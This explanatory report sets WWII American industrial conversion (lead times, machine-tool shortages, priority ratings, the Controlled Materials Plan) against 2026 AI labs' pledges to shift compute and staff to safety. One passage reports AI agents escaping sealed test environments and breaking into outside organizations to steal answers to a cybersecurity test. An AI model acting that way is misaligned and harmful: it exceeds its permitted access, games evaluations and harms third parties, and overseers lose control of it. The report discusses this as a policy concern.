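# How quickly industries can redirect productive capacity, and what that implies for AI labs' safety commitments

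## What it means to redirect an industry, and why AI labs are compared with wartime factories

Industrial mobilization means redirecting an economy's factories, workers and materials towards the goods needed in a war or another emergency. The best-known case is the United States in the Second World War, when companies that had made cars, refrigerators and typewriters switched to making aircraft engines, guns and ammunition. A related problem arose in AI in 2026, when staff and executives at the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, began to argue publicly that progress might have to slow so that safety work could catch up. A slowdown by itself only provides time. To use that time, a lab has to move computing power, researchers and AI systems from other work to safety, much as wartime governments had to redirect steel, machine tools and toolmakers.

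### Capacity, conversion and expansion

An industry's productive capacity is the highest output it can sustain with its plant, tools, materials, skilled labour and management. Plant means buildings and sites, with their power and transport. In metalworking, tools include general machines that cut and press metal, and the dies, jigs and fixtures that fit those machines to one product. Management covers the people who can break a drawing down into a sequence of operations, find subcontractors and keep a line running. The scarcest of these resources limits output. For example, a factory with enough floor space, steel and workers still can't start production until someone has cut the dies.

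Conversion switches existing plant and workers from one product to another, while expansion adds new plant, machines or workers. A country at war does both, and popular accounts tend not to distinguish them. Ford's bomber factory at Willow Run, Michigan, was mostly expansion, though it is often cited as an example of the car industry's conversion. The site was farmland until 1941, the building was new, and so were most of the machines and much of the workforce. Ford converted mainly its own management and engineering talent. Conversion reduces output of the old product, since a plant that makes tank parts has stopped making cars. Expansion avoids that loss, but it needs builders, machine tools and spare workers, and it is slow where those are scarce.

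A company that just changes customers has not redirected its productive capacity. An American aircraft maker that sold a bomber to France in early 1940 and the same model to the US Army two years later had changed only where its deliveries went. Such a switch can take little longer than the paperwork, so counting it as conversion makes industries seem faster to redirect than they are.

### American mobilization from 1939 to 1945

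The United States had mobilized its industry badly once before. When it entered the First World War, after 32 months of fighting in Europe, its factories were already full of British and French orders, yet its own troops fought largely with French and British munitions (Gropman, 1996, *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*). Congress responded with the National Defense Act of 1920, which made the Assistant Secretary of War responsible for planning industrial mobilization, and a planning branch under a colonel began the work in 1921. The planners expected the next mobilization to go better, but Gropman concludes that they were wrong.

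The main dates and agencies of that next round are these:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 1939 | President Roosevelt's administration set up the War Resources Board, the first federal agency meant to analyse mobilization options. It lasted only a few months. Germany invaded Poland on 1 September. |
| May 1940 | As German armies broke into France, Roosevelt called for the capacity to build 50,000 aircraft a year and revived the National Defense Advisory Commission: seven advisers with no chairman and little power of their own. |
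| January 1941 | The Office of Production Management took over most of the commission's industrial work, under William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors, and the union leader Sidney Hillman. The armed services went on placing their own contracts. |
| March 1941 | Congress passed the Lend-Lease Act, which let the president supply munitions to countries whose defence he judged vital, without payment in advance. |
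| August 1941 | Roosevelt added a Supply Priorities and Allocations Board to settle rival military and civilian claims on materials. |
| December 1941 | Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and the United States entered the war. |
| January 1942 | The War Production Board, under the former Sears, Roebuck executive Donald Nelson, replaced both earlier bodies, with authority over production and materials across the economy. Civilian car production ended the next month. |
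| November 1942 | The board announced the Controlled Materials Plan, a system for dividing up steel, copper and aluminium. It took full effect in mid-1943. |
| May 1943 | Roosevelt placed an Office of War Mobilization, under James Byrnes, above the competing agencies. |
| Late 1943 to early 1944 | Munitions output reached its peak. |
| 1945 | Germany surrendered in May and Japan in August. The War Production Board closed in November. |

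The last agency in this list was created 45 months after the first. Gropman attributes much of the delay to disagreement, because neither government nor business had a common view in the late 1930s of the danger or of what to do about it. The historians he cites disagree about who was to blame. Paul Koistinen holds that Roosevelt's administrative style, together with the special interests of the military and industry, made the effort inefficient. Robert Cuff replies that the president had little freedom to act, because private business had already shown that it could keep its prerogatives through an economic crisis and a war.

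Even so, the results were very large. Gropman says that at the peak the United States was making almost as many munitions as all its allies and enemies put together. Between 1939 and 1944, gross national product grew by 52 percent and industrial output tripled. Consumer spending also rose, which it did in no other combatant country. Gropman nevertheless refuses to call it a miracle. The country had abundant raw materials, good transport, a large skilled workforce and two oceans between its factories and enemy bombers, and he judges that Germany raised its productivity by more once it gave up its strategy of short wars.

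He also notes that five million Americans were still out of work at the end of 1941. A good part of the American expansion therefore came from putting idle people to work in new plants, and households did not have to consume less overall to make room for it. An industry already running at full capacity would have found the same shift harder, so comparisons between AI labs and the factories of 1942 should account for these favourable starting conditions.

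### What an AI lab has to redirect

A frontier lab's capacity consists mainly of compute, researchers and AI agents. Compute is the computing capacity the lab owns or rents, mostly AI chips in data centres. The researchers include the engineers who keep very large training runs going. Agents are AI models that carry out long tasks, such as writing and testing software, with little supervision. They already do a large share of the work. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's internal code, according to the Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

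Agents have no close counterpart in a car plant, because they do the work of skilled labour but exist only while chips are running them. A lab that assigns ten thousand agents to a new problem is therefore assigning chips. Chips are unusually versatile and, unlike a press die for a car door, can be put to a second use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pointed out in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the computing resources that train a model can afterwards run millions of copies of it.

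Labs put this capacity to three main uses:

- Serving customers, which means running finished models for people and companies that pay. Running a trained model, for customers or inside the lab, is called inference.
- Capability research, which is work meant to make models more able. It includes training new ones.
- Safety research, which is work meant to make models less likely to cause serious harm. One large branch is alignment, the attempt to make a model's goals and behaviour match what its developers intended. Others test models for dangerous abilities or devise ways to monitor them.

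The factory terms apply fairly well to AI labs. A lab that moves chips and people from capability research to safety research has converted capacity. If it rents another data centre for safety work and continues its capability research as before, it has expanded. Letting outside safety researchers use a finished model may be very useful to them, but it is close to a change of customer. AI labs can also relabel existing work, an option tank makers lacked. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell, so a lab could report a larger safety effort without changing anyone's work.

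AI labs are compared with wartime factories because in both cases private firms hold the capacity, profitable work already fills it, and a firm that gives up that work alone loses its market to rivals. But the wartime government placed enormous orders and paid for them, which mattered because, as Secretary of War Henry Stimson frankly put it, in a capitalist country "you've got to let business make money out of the process". Nobody places orders on that scale for safety research. Safety research is also harder to measure. An inspector could walk through a plant and count tanks, but a lab's safety output consists of findings and methods whose worth may be unclear for years.

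### Why the question came up in 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its own agents had escaped a closed test environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. *AISN #78*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that Anthropic then searched its own records and found that several Claude models had broken into three organizations from supposedly sealed environments, the earliest in April. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company's breach had forced it to pause model training. A lab can evidently stop a training run when it is alarmed enough, but that is much simpler than finding other useful work for the lab's chips and staff.

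A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading labs published a short statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. A copy that akrolsmir (2026) took that day lists 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August. Many were senior, including Amodei and several of his co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's vice president for AI safety and alignment. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

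The signatories' only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance ..." for deliberately pacing automated AI development, which means slowing the development of the most capable models. Nolan (2026) stressed in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down at that moment. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told her that they did not want a pause. They listed uses for any time gained, including better security measures and stronger oversight, but they promised no chips, staff or money for these, and as employees they mostly could not have done so.

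The signatories addressed the request to a government because each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and a joint slowdown would need some way for every participant to check on the others. One signatory, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like labs to start designing these checks voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

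Amodei (2026) went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he gave two reasons for slowing the growth of capabilities: AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and the Hugging Face attack showed what badly aligned agents will do. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet's machinery. Under his three-step plan, labs would first give outside evaluators the kind of continuing access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and governments would then seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training.

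His case depends on what labs do with the time. He thought proposals to slow down made little sense in 2023, because the models of that day were too weak to teach anyone much about alignment. Studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that researchers can learn a lot from current models, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also argues that human alignment researchers are too scarce and too slow, so AI systems will have to do much of the work, but that it still matters how much time those systems have.

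By the end of November, Amodei had proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI's improvement of itself, and had reported that embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had also delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It did so mainly to secure its model weights (the files that make up a trained model) and to improve alignment. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model in capability research. This wait loosely resembles the wartime limitation order, by which the government cut or stopped production of a civilian good. It is much weaker, since it holds back one model for two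 weeks and leaves the lab free to continue capability research with older models and the same chips.

Critics have raised two objections to the plan. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed the essay but thinks that making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years, which would require an agreement with China because Chinese labs are nowhere near that far behind. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should police itself at all, since by his account Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public.

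The industrial record bears on two practical questions in this dispute. The first is how fast capacity can move. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If a lab needs four months to get chips and teams working productively on new problems, a six-week delay ends before the work has properly begun, but if it needs only a few days, even a short delay is worth having. The second question is what makes a promise to move capacity believable when the firm would profit from breaking it and outsiders cannot easily see how it uses its chips. OpenAI made such a promise in 2023, pledging 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people.

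## Lead time: how long conversion took and where the months went

Lead time is the time from a decision or order to output at the planned rate. Popular accounts that stop at the first delivery, which comes much earlier, make mobilization look faster than it was. During the Second World War, new American aircraft assembly plants took an average of 18 months to produce their first acceptable aircraft and 31 months to reach full operation, according to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of the official history of the Army Air Forces. About two-fifths of the lead time therefore came after the first aircraft.

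The averages varied with what a company started from:

| Starting point | Average months to full operation |
|---|---|
| New aircraft assembly plant | 31 |
| Working aircraft plant, switched to another type of aircraft | 28 |
| Working aircraft plant, expanded | 21 |
| New aircraft engine plant | 23 |
| Car engine factory, converted to aircraft engines | about 23 |

Switching types took 28 months, but a plant lost less than 28 months of production because it kept making the old aircraft while its staff prepared for the new one. Across the whole programme, conversion was usually faster than new construction, but the last two rows show almost no advantage for aircraft engines. The special machinery took about as long to make as a new plant took to build, so a company with a working engine factory was hardly any faster than one that started with an empty field.

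### The stages

Lead time has seven parts: decision, product design, tooling, plant, labour training, supply of parts and build-up to the full rate.

The decision alone could take half a year. General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Corps, recommended new bomber plants early in September 1940. Roosevelt approved two in mid-November, planners found in December that they needed four, and the companies signed the construction contracts in February and March 1941. The armed services also had trouble settling what they wanted. Another chapter of *The Army Air Forces in World War II* recounts that William Knudsen, who ran production for the advisory commission, kept asking them, "How many pieces do you want?" Arnold gave him a list of aircraft by type in June 1940, but it changed many times.

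Product design includes turning a working weapon into drawings and a sequence of operations that a factory can repeat. Early orders for one light tank, the M2A4, involved 2,800 different parts and 2,000 blueprints, according to *Arsenal in Transition* (Wanek 2026), a study of the car industry's conversion. Tooling comes next. Chrysler needed about 1,000 machine tools and 8,500 special fixtures before it could produce the M3 medium tank.

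A shortage of one part can delay the whole product. In November 1942 a shortage of steel tracks delayed more than 10,000 tanks, according to Wanek. Outsiders most easily overlook the build-up stage, because the factory is already standing and has turned out its first products. In December 1942 Arnold told his staff that the four bomber plants contracted for in early 1941 were running at 20 percent of capacity or less. They would not reach full operation until late 1943. The country had enough factory space by then, and deliveries were late because of poor management and shortages of materials and labour.

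### A worked critical path

Some of these stages can overlap. Builders can pour a floor while toolmakers cut dies and instructors train riveters. But nobody can cut a die before the drawing exists, test a production line before its essential machines arrive, or speed up a process that does not yet work. The longest chain of steps that must happen in order, called the critical path, sets the total time.

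The schedule below shows months from the start of work on a new bomber plant. The 18 months to a first aircraft and the 13 months of build-up are the official averages. The breakdown of the first 18 months is illustrative, though the ten months for machine tools fall within the six to twelve that Wanek gives as the usual delivery time. Slack is how late a step can run without delaying the first aircraft.

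| Step | Duration in months | Starts at month | Ends at month | Slack in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings and sequence of operations | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Building | 10 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Machine tools, from order to delivery | 10 | 4 | 14 | 0 |
| Dies, jigs and fixtures | 9 | 4 | 13 | 1 |
| Finding and starting parts suppliers | 8 | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| Hiring and training the first workers | 5 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
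| Installation, trials and first aircraft | 4 | 14 | 18 | 0 |
| Build-up to full rate | 13 | 18 | 31 | 0 |

The critical path took 31 months: 4 for drawings, 10 for machine tools, 4 for installation and 13 for build-up. Adding the five or six months spent on the decision brings the total to about three years. According to Warfare History Network, Knudsen also expected in 1940 that it would take about three years, with 18 months to get the tools in place and another 18 to reach peak output.

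Suppose the company already owns a suitable building, as in the case of the converted engine factories. This removes ten months of construction, but the first aircraft still arrives in month 18 because the machine tools also take ten months. If the tools also arrive in six months instead of ten, the company gains only one month, because the dies still take nine. To gain all four months, managers would also have to cut the time for dies to six months and the time for suppliers from eight months to six.

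Late design changes cause delays for the same reason. If the customer alters the design in month 12 and the toolmakers need five months to remake the affected dies, those dies are ready in month 17 and the first aircraft is three months late, even if everything else is on schedule.

The most effective way to save time was to start tooling before the decision was complete. On 15 August 1940, while a dispute over profits and taxes was still holding up aircraft contracts, the War Department authorized manufacturers to buy jigs, dies, tools and materials, which cost more than the new buildings.

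### The machine-tool bottleneck

Every munitions programme needed lathes, milling machines and other machine tools at the same time. Wanek writes that in 1940 most of the machine tools used in American industry came from about 200 small companies averaging fewer than 100 employees. Many of these companies hesitated to expand because they feared bankruptcy if the orders stopped. Machine-tool makers also need machine tools, so the industry had to expand its own capacity before it could help other industries expand.

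The six-to-twelve-month wait for tools began late because a company usually ordered them only after it had settled the main contract for the tank or engine. Some companies hoarded machines they were not using. Tank makers were at a further disadvantage because the Navy and the Air Corps had higher priority for tools than the Army's Ordnance Department.

The shortage of machine tools caused delays across the aircraft programme. In the spring of 1941 Curtiss-Wright, Ford, Allison and Continental were all behind on engine deliveries because they lacked machine tools, according to *The Production Record*, the next chapter of the air force history. The bomber plant that the Martin company ran at Omaha was supposed to be fully equipped by 1 January 1942 but had only half its tools on that date. Almost every major aircraft manufacturer blamed machine tools for its delays at some point. Manufacturers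 had an interest in blaming suppliers, and officials often replied that management was at fault, but the Omaha figure is good evidence that the shortage was real.

The government responded to the shortage by financing new tools and searching for existing ones. It put common types of new tools in a pool from which it could assign them to contractors. Victory (1942), a government bulletin, reported that in February 1942 Ernest Kanzler, head of the War Production Board's automotive branch, was checking the whole car industry for critical metalworking machines. By the end of that year the aircraft industry had most of the tools it needed, and by the middle of 1943 the country had a substantial surplus. The shortage thus lasted about two and a half years from the first large orders in 1940.

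### The car industry in 1941 and 1942

The government first tried to convert the car industry gradually. On 17 April 1941 Knudsen proposed that companies make 20 percent fewer cars from August. The cut was to be measured against output over the preceding twelve months, so companies built as many cars as they could before it began. They also stockpiled steel. In August the government and the industry settled on a deeper cut of about 43 percent over the following year. Its main purpose was to save metal, and it led to little conversion.

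In 1941 the auto industry made munitions worth $933 million, a quarter of the value of its cars and trucks. More than half of these munitions, by value, were military vehicles and parts, which required little if any conversion. Aircraft engines and parts were worth less than 5 percent as much as the cars and trucks.

After Pearl Harbor, the government froze car sales on 1 January 1942, and the new War Production Board ordered production to end once companies had filled their January quotas. *Expansion of Aircraft Production* dates the halt to after 31 January, while *The Auto Industry Goes to War*, an article on an American history-teaching site, dates the last cars to 22 February, evidently because companies needed part of February to fill those quotas. Crews then broke the large machines out of their foundations with jackhammers, stripped out and rebuilt the conveyors, and sent half-finished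 parts to be melted down.

By June 1942 the car industry had finished the major part of its conversion, and about 66 percent of its machine tools were on war work. Before the war, the car companies had estimated that they could convert only 10 or 15 percent of their tools. By July, Wanek reports, an estimated 95 percent of the industry was in defence production. Time magazine later counted 505,000 workers on Detroit's arms payroll, slightly more than the 498,000 who had made cars at the peak in 1941.

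The four months from February to June understate the lead time for converting an industry, for two reasons. The figures count tools and people assigned to war work, and a machine can be on war work for a long time before it contributes to output at the planned rate. The companies had also started much earlier. They already held about $4 billion in munitions orders at the time of Pearl Harbor, and had spent up to 18 months on drawings, tool orders and new plants. When car production stopped, workers, materials and floor space went into a programme whose slowest steps were already well under way.

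On 13 February 1942, Donald Nelson, chairman of the War Production Board, told trade editors that the country had "wasted the golden months" in which it could have expanded its basic industries. He argued, according to the transcript in the board's *Converting Industry* (1942), that the remaining ten months of 1942 were too short to install a lot of new machinery and prepare it for mass production. He wanted to get more output from the machines already making munitions, and then to switch machines making other goods, such as typewriters, to war work.

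### Products close to a car and far from one

How soon a converted factory produced in volume depended on how closely the new product resembled the old one. Economists use the term "asset specificity" for how much value a machine, site or skill loses when put to another use. Sometimes the loss was close to zero. Speakers at Nelson's conference described a fishnet mill that had switched to making camouflage nets and a hair-curler maker that was producing clamps for aircraft assembly. The car industry's equivalent was army trucks and jeeps. Existing plants made most of them, and they were already in volume production when car production stopped, so there was hardly any lead time to measure.

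Aircraft engines were much further away, although both products are petrol engines with pistons and crankshafts. The journalist Joseph Geschelin (1942), in *Conversion for War*, compared two engines from divisions of General Motors, the Allison aircraft engine and the Cadillac car engine:

| Part | Allison aircraft engine | Cadillac car engine |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting rod | 93 operations | 25 operations |
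| Crankshaft | 80 operations | 62 operations |
| Cylinder block | 17 pieces | 1 piece |

These counts allow a rough estimate of how many machines a factory could reuse. Suppose each operation needs its own machine, both lines run at the same pace, and every old machine suits the new part. The Cadillac crankshaft line would then supply 62 of the 80 machines for the Allison crankshaft, or 78 percent. The connecting-rod line would supply 25 of 93, or 27 percent, and managers would have to find the other 68. The true shares were probably lower, because not every old machine would have fitted. The parts of one engine could therefore differ widely in specificity, and factories could not complete the engine until they could make the most difficult part.

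Geschelin was discussing plants that had converted with almost no new machine tools, so his examples probably lean towards the easier cases. In a harder case, Ford had to design 8,128 new machine tools to make aircraft engines, according to Wanek. Chrysler took on a giant engine plant in Chicago after Pearl Harbor, and late in 1943 it still had only three-quarters of the roughly 7,000 tools it needed there.

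A car engine factory that began converting when car production stopped, and took the official average of 23 months, would have reached full output around January 1944. American aircraft engine production peaked in August 1944, 30 months after the stop, with car companies making more than two-thirds of the total.

Tanks came sooner, mainly because work on them had started earlier. The country made about 4,000 in 1941, before the stop, and almost 25,000 in 1942. Output peaked at about 4,000 a month.

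Conversion time for guns is harder to measure from the date civilian production stopped, but even an experienced maker needed a long time to deliver. When the US Army asked the Swedish company Bofors about its 40 mm anti-aircraft gun in 1937, Bofors replied that it could not deliver guns and ammunition in less than two years, according to *40 mm Bofors History*. It offered to sell the manufacturing rights instead. Chrysler later built the gun in quantity, spreading the work over eleven of its factories and some 2,000 subcontractors.

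Most of the car industry's work was on unfamiliar products. General Motors estimated that two-thirds of its war production consisted of items it had never made before (Mazzeno, 2021, *American automobile industry in the 1940s*).

### The Detroit tank plant and Willow Run

Popular accounts of Detroit's war production focus mostly on Chrysler's tank plant, just outside the city, and Ford's B-24 heavy bomber plant at Willow Run, near Ypsilanti.

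| | Chrysler, Detroit tank plant | Ford, Willow Run |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Contract on 15 August 1940 | Ford joined the B-24 programme in the winter of 1940–41 |
| Construction began | September 1940 | Spring 1941 |
| First delivery | 24 April 1941 | September 1942 |
| High output | Full operation in early 1942 | Peak of 428 complete bombers in August 1944 |

Chrysler's engineers had never seen a tank when they took the job. They went to the Army's arsenal at Rock Island, Illinois, to look at one and collect the blueprints, according to a brochure by the Army's tank command, TACOM (2014). They had a full-size wooden model ready in under five weeks. *American Tanks*, a news agency report of August 1940, said operations would begin within thirteen months. Chrysler delivered its first tank a little over eight months after the contract, going by the date on the history site WW2DB. Full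 operation took roughly another nine months.

Chrysler managed this even though the Army replaced the original tank, the M2A1, with the M3 before production could start. The company had barely begun making the M3 when the Army declared it obsolete in favour of the M4 Sherman. Chrysler's president, K. T. Keller, said after the war that the plant never had all the machine tools its schedules required.

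Willow Run took about 17 months from the start of construction to its first delivery, close to the average for new assembly plants. Production then took another 23 months to peak, against an average of 13 months from first aircraft to full operation. The comparison is a little unfair to Ford, since a peak can come after a plant reaches its planned rate, and bomber plants were slower than fighter plants. But Ford delivered only 1,315 of its 6,791 complete B-24s before 1944. Time reported an official's forecast that Willow Run would be turning out 500 aircraft a month "by the time the next snow flies", and it snowed in Detroit the next day. Later, in September 1943, the Army's Materiel Command despaired of the schedule and seriously proposed that the government take over the plant's management.

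Design changes caused much of the delay. The B-24 was already in production elsewhere, and the Army kept changing its requirements in response to combat experience. Wanek counts 372 modifications to the initial design, which took Ford 48,000 engineering hours and 290,000 hours of retooling labour (20 and about 120 person-years, at 2,400 hours a year). A change to the nose turret in 1943 took another 53,000 engineering hours and 208,000 hours of retooling.

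Ford's own methods made these changes more expensive. Its mass production depended on a fixed design, so each modification required a slow, costly update to the assembly line, according to The Henry Ford's museum account, *Willow Run Bomber Plant*. Ford also cut many of its press dies from hard steel, as it did for car bodies. Aircraft makers commonly used softer metal, which wore out sooner but which they could melt and recast when a part changed. Hard dies save money over a very long run of identical parts, but the B-24's design changed too often in 1942 and 1943 for such a run.

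Ford eventually adopted a block system, in which it built a set number of aircraft to the old design while preparing the line for the next batch of changes. From January 1942 the Army moved many alterations out of the factories by sending new aircraft to separate modification centres, which employed more than 45,000 people at their peak. This kept the assembly lines moving, but some of the bombers counted as delivered still needed hundreds of hours of work before they were fit for a particular theatre of war.

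Willow Run's location also caused problems. The plant was some 30 miles from Detroit, with little housing nearby, and many workers had to drive long distances while the government was rationing petrol and tyres. Workers who can't find a room near a plant tend not to stay. High turnover was a problem across the aircraft industry. In 1942 manufacturers had to hire 2,100 people to increase their workforce by 1,000.

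The plant eventually succeeded. At its peak it completed a bomber every 63 minutes on average, according to The Henry Ford's *Building the B-24 Center Wing in Record Time*, and in 1944 it produced more airframe weight than any other plant in the country.

The government paid for both the tank plant and Willow Run, and both count as expansion because they were new buildings. They were typical of the car companies' early war work. By October 1941, Wanek reports, the companies planned to do 62 percent of their defence work in new government-financed facilities and 38 percent in converted ones. Even the first two contracts for car makers to build other companies' aircraft engines displaced no cars, because Packard used an empty Detroit factory and Ford put up a new building.

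Contrary to the popular story, therefore, tanks and bombers mostly did not come off car lines soon after car production stopped. The story is closer to the truth for trucks, jeeps and the many components that converted shops supplied to final assembly plants. For tanks and bombers, the car companies converted managers, engineers and toolmakers, who could start work on a new product long before car production stopped.

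### Training workers and managers

Training time depended on the job. Someone who drilled or riveted the same few holes all day could learn the work in weeks, while a toolmaker's apprenticeship usually lasted about four years. Before the war, highly skilled mechanics built each aircraft from the floor up, adjusting parts as they went. Manufacturers could not have trained enough of these mechanics in time, so they divided the work into small, repeated tasks and built the precision into the tools. They could then take on large numbers of unskilled recruits, including many women and Black workers whom they had seldom hired before.

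This solution shifted the shortage to experienced workers, because the more a line relied on beginners, the more it needed experienced people to design the operations, make the fixtures and supervise. The aircraft industry had no serious trouble recruiting enough workers overall, but skilled labour stayed scarce, and the Army Air Forces arranged draft deferments for many technicians. In 1943 it also released men from active service to work at an engine plant in New Jersey, at first for six months and then for twelve.

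Management took the longest to build up. The five leading airframe companies employed an average of 3,500 people each at the end of 1938 and more than 100,000 five years later. One study quoted in *The Production Record* ranked the time they needed to expand their management and form working teams among the main limits on the speed of the expansion. Officials could not order teams that had already run a large aircraft factory together the way they could order lathes.

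### 1917 and 1918

Long lead times also explain much of why American troops in the First World War fought largely with French and British weapons. The United States declared war in April 1917, and the armistice came 19 months later. In the 1940s, a new aircraft assembly plant needed 18 months to produce its first acceptable aircraft. Aircraft were far simpler in 1917, so that figure does not apply directly. Even so, a programme that began with the declaration of war had little chance of reaching full output before the armistice.

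Gropman notes that the National Defense Act of 1916 had already created a mechanism for mobilizing industry, but decisions still took a long time. According to a U.S. Army history, the War Industries Board, the civilian agency that settled priorities between competing orders, came close to central control of the war economy only late in the war and lacked data on needs and resources throughout. By the end, American factories were producing on a very large scale, but much of the equipment arrived too late to be used. The first American-built tanks, copies of a French Renault design, reached France nine days after the armistice.

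## Compulsion: priorities, stop orders and allocation of materials

American officials entered the Second World War relying mainly on priority ratings, as the War Industries Board had in 1918, but by 1942 the system had failed.

Compulsion here means a legal order, backed by a penalty, that makes a firm use its capacity in a way it would not have chosen. The main American statute was the Second War Powers Act of 1942, which widened powers Congress had granted earlier. It let the president put defence orders ahead of all others, require firms to accept them, and allocate scarce materials and facilities "in such manner, upon such conditions and to such extent" as he thought necessary. Roosevelt delegated these powers to the War Production Board.

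### The four tools

| Tool | What a firm had to do | Legal basis | Wartime use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority rating | Fill a rated order before lower-rated and unrated ones | Priority clause of the Second War Powers Act, and earlier laws | Materials and parts for military contracts, from the summer of 1940 |
| Limitation order | Cut or stop production of a civilian good | Allocation clause of the same Act | The end of car production in early 1942 |
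| Compulsory order | Accept a particular order and carry it out | Priority clause; also the Selective Training and Service Act of 1940 | Scarce components, from February 1943 |
| Plant seizure | Hand control of the plant to the government | The 1940 Act, if the owner refused an order; otherwise the president's general powers | North American Aviation's plant at Inglewood, California, in June 1941 |

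The board issued about 350 limitation orders, most of them in 1942. Gropman reports that Nelson, its chairman, used his power to end less important production more often than any of his other powers. Two of his orders, in February and May 1942, stopped production of more than 400 civilian products that contained iron or steel, and many small firms that could not convert suffered badly. A stop order takes effect quickly because a firm needs no new tools to stop, but it produces no munitions by itself. It is also easier to bear when the product is durable, because people can keep using the existing stock. The government kept a stockpile of about 520,000 new vehicles for drivers it considered essential, according to *The Auto Industry Goes to War*, and by April 1944 only 30,000 of the cars remained.

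The board could compel any producer to accept war work but rarely had to. Gropman thinks that advertising this power made using it mostly unnecessary. The scarcest components were an exception. From February 1943, buyers needed the board's approval for each order of these, and the board could choose the factory, which had to accept the order if the buyer met its regular price and terms.

Seizure was the most drastic of the four tools and usually followed a labour dispute. Troops took over the Inglewood aircraft plant during a strike, for example. A seized plant had the same machines and staff as before, so seizure could restart a production line that a dispute had stopped, but it could not supply missing tools or steel.

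### Why priority ratings broke down

A rating set an order's place in the supplier's queue. The first scale had three letters, each divided into ten grades. A steel mill, for example, had to fill A-1 orders before A-2 orders, and all A orders before any B orders. This system works well as long as few orders hold the top grade.

*The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) explains why most orders soon had an A-1 rating. Officials risked blame if they gave a contract a low rating and the goods came late, but faced no penalty for rating it too high. Prime contractors, the firms that dealt directly with the government, could also rate their orders to suppliers, and they too chose A-1. Ratings did not expire, and officials did not have to keep the total within the supply of metal. An A-1 rating therefore became only a "hunting license", which let a firm seek materials but did not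 guarantee them.

The government responded by adding grades at the top. In November 1941 it split A-1 into ten steps, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and it later added AA and AAA. The same incentives applied to each new grade. By June 1942 Washington was receiving as many as 130,000 applications for ratings in a week.

When two orders had the same rating, the manufacturer had to fill the one that arrived first, which rewarded officials for ordering early and asking for too much. *Full Tide of War*, part of the government's history of its wartime administration, describes shipyards holding steel they could not use for 18 months while the Navy urgently needed escort vessels to fight submarines.

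Suppose a mill can roll 100 tons of steel a month. A cargo-ship yard orders first and asks for 60 tons, although it can use only 20 this month. A tank maker then orders 40 tons, and an escort-vessel yard orders another 40. Both can use all their steel immediately. If the escorts are rated A-1, the tanks A-2 and the cargo ships A-3, the mill sends them 40, 40 and 20 tons respectively, and all the steel is used. The table shows the damage when all three orders are rated A-1, and the result if the board allots the steel instead.

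| Programme, in order of arrival | Tons ordered | Tons usable this month | Tons delivered if all are A-1 | Tons delivered under allotment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo ships | 60 | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Tanks | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Escort vessels | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 140 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The mill rolls 100 tons in both cases, but when every order is rated A-1, only 60 tons go into use that month and the most urgent programme gets nothing. A new AA grade for the escorts would help only until the other two buyers obtained it. Allotment works because the board issues rights to exactly 100 tons, so the mill can honour all of them, whatever order they arrive in. But the board has to find out that the cargo yard can use only 20 tons, and the yard has little reason to volunteer this. An AI lab has the same problem with ratings, on a small scale, when every team marks its jobs as urgent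 on a shared cluster of chips.

### The Controlled Materials Plan

Under the Production Requirements Plan, the board's first replacement for ratings, each manufacturer reported its orders and stocks of materials. Officials in Washington then decided how much metal each plant could buy. They had too few staff for the work, and the armed services opposed the plan.

In September 1942 Nelson made Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker, responsible for materials. Eberstadt put the rival groups in a locked room with British advisers, who explained how Britain allocated steel. They compromised on the Controlled Materials Plan, announced on 2 November. It covered carbon steel, alloy steel, copper and aluminium in listed forms and shapes, according to the War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942). Almost every weapon contained at least one of these metals, so officials could limit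 a whole programme by limiting its supply of metal.

The plan worked in five steps:

1. Each claimant agency, a government body that spoke for a group of users, estimated how much metal its programmes would need. The U.S. Naval Institute (1943) counted fourteen such agencies, including the War and Navy Departments, the Department of Agriculture and the Office of Civilian Supply.
2. The board's Requirements Committee compared the claims with the expected supply and allotted each agency a share for the quarter.
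3. The agency adjusted its programmes to that share and divided the metal among its prime contractors.
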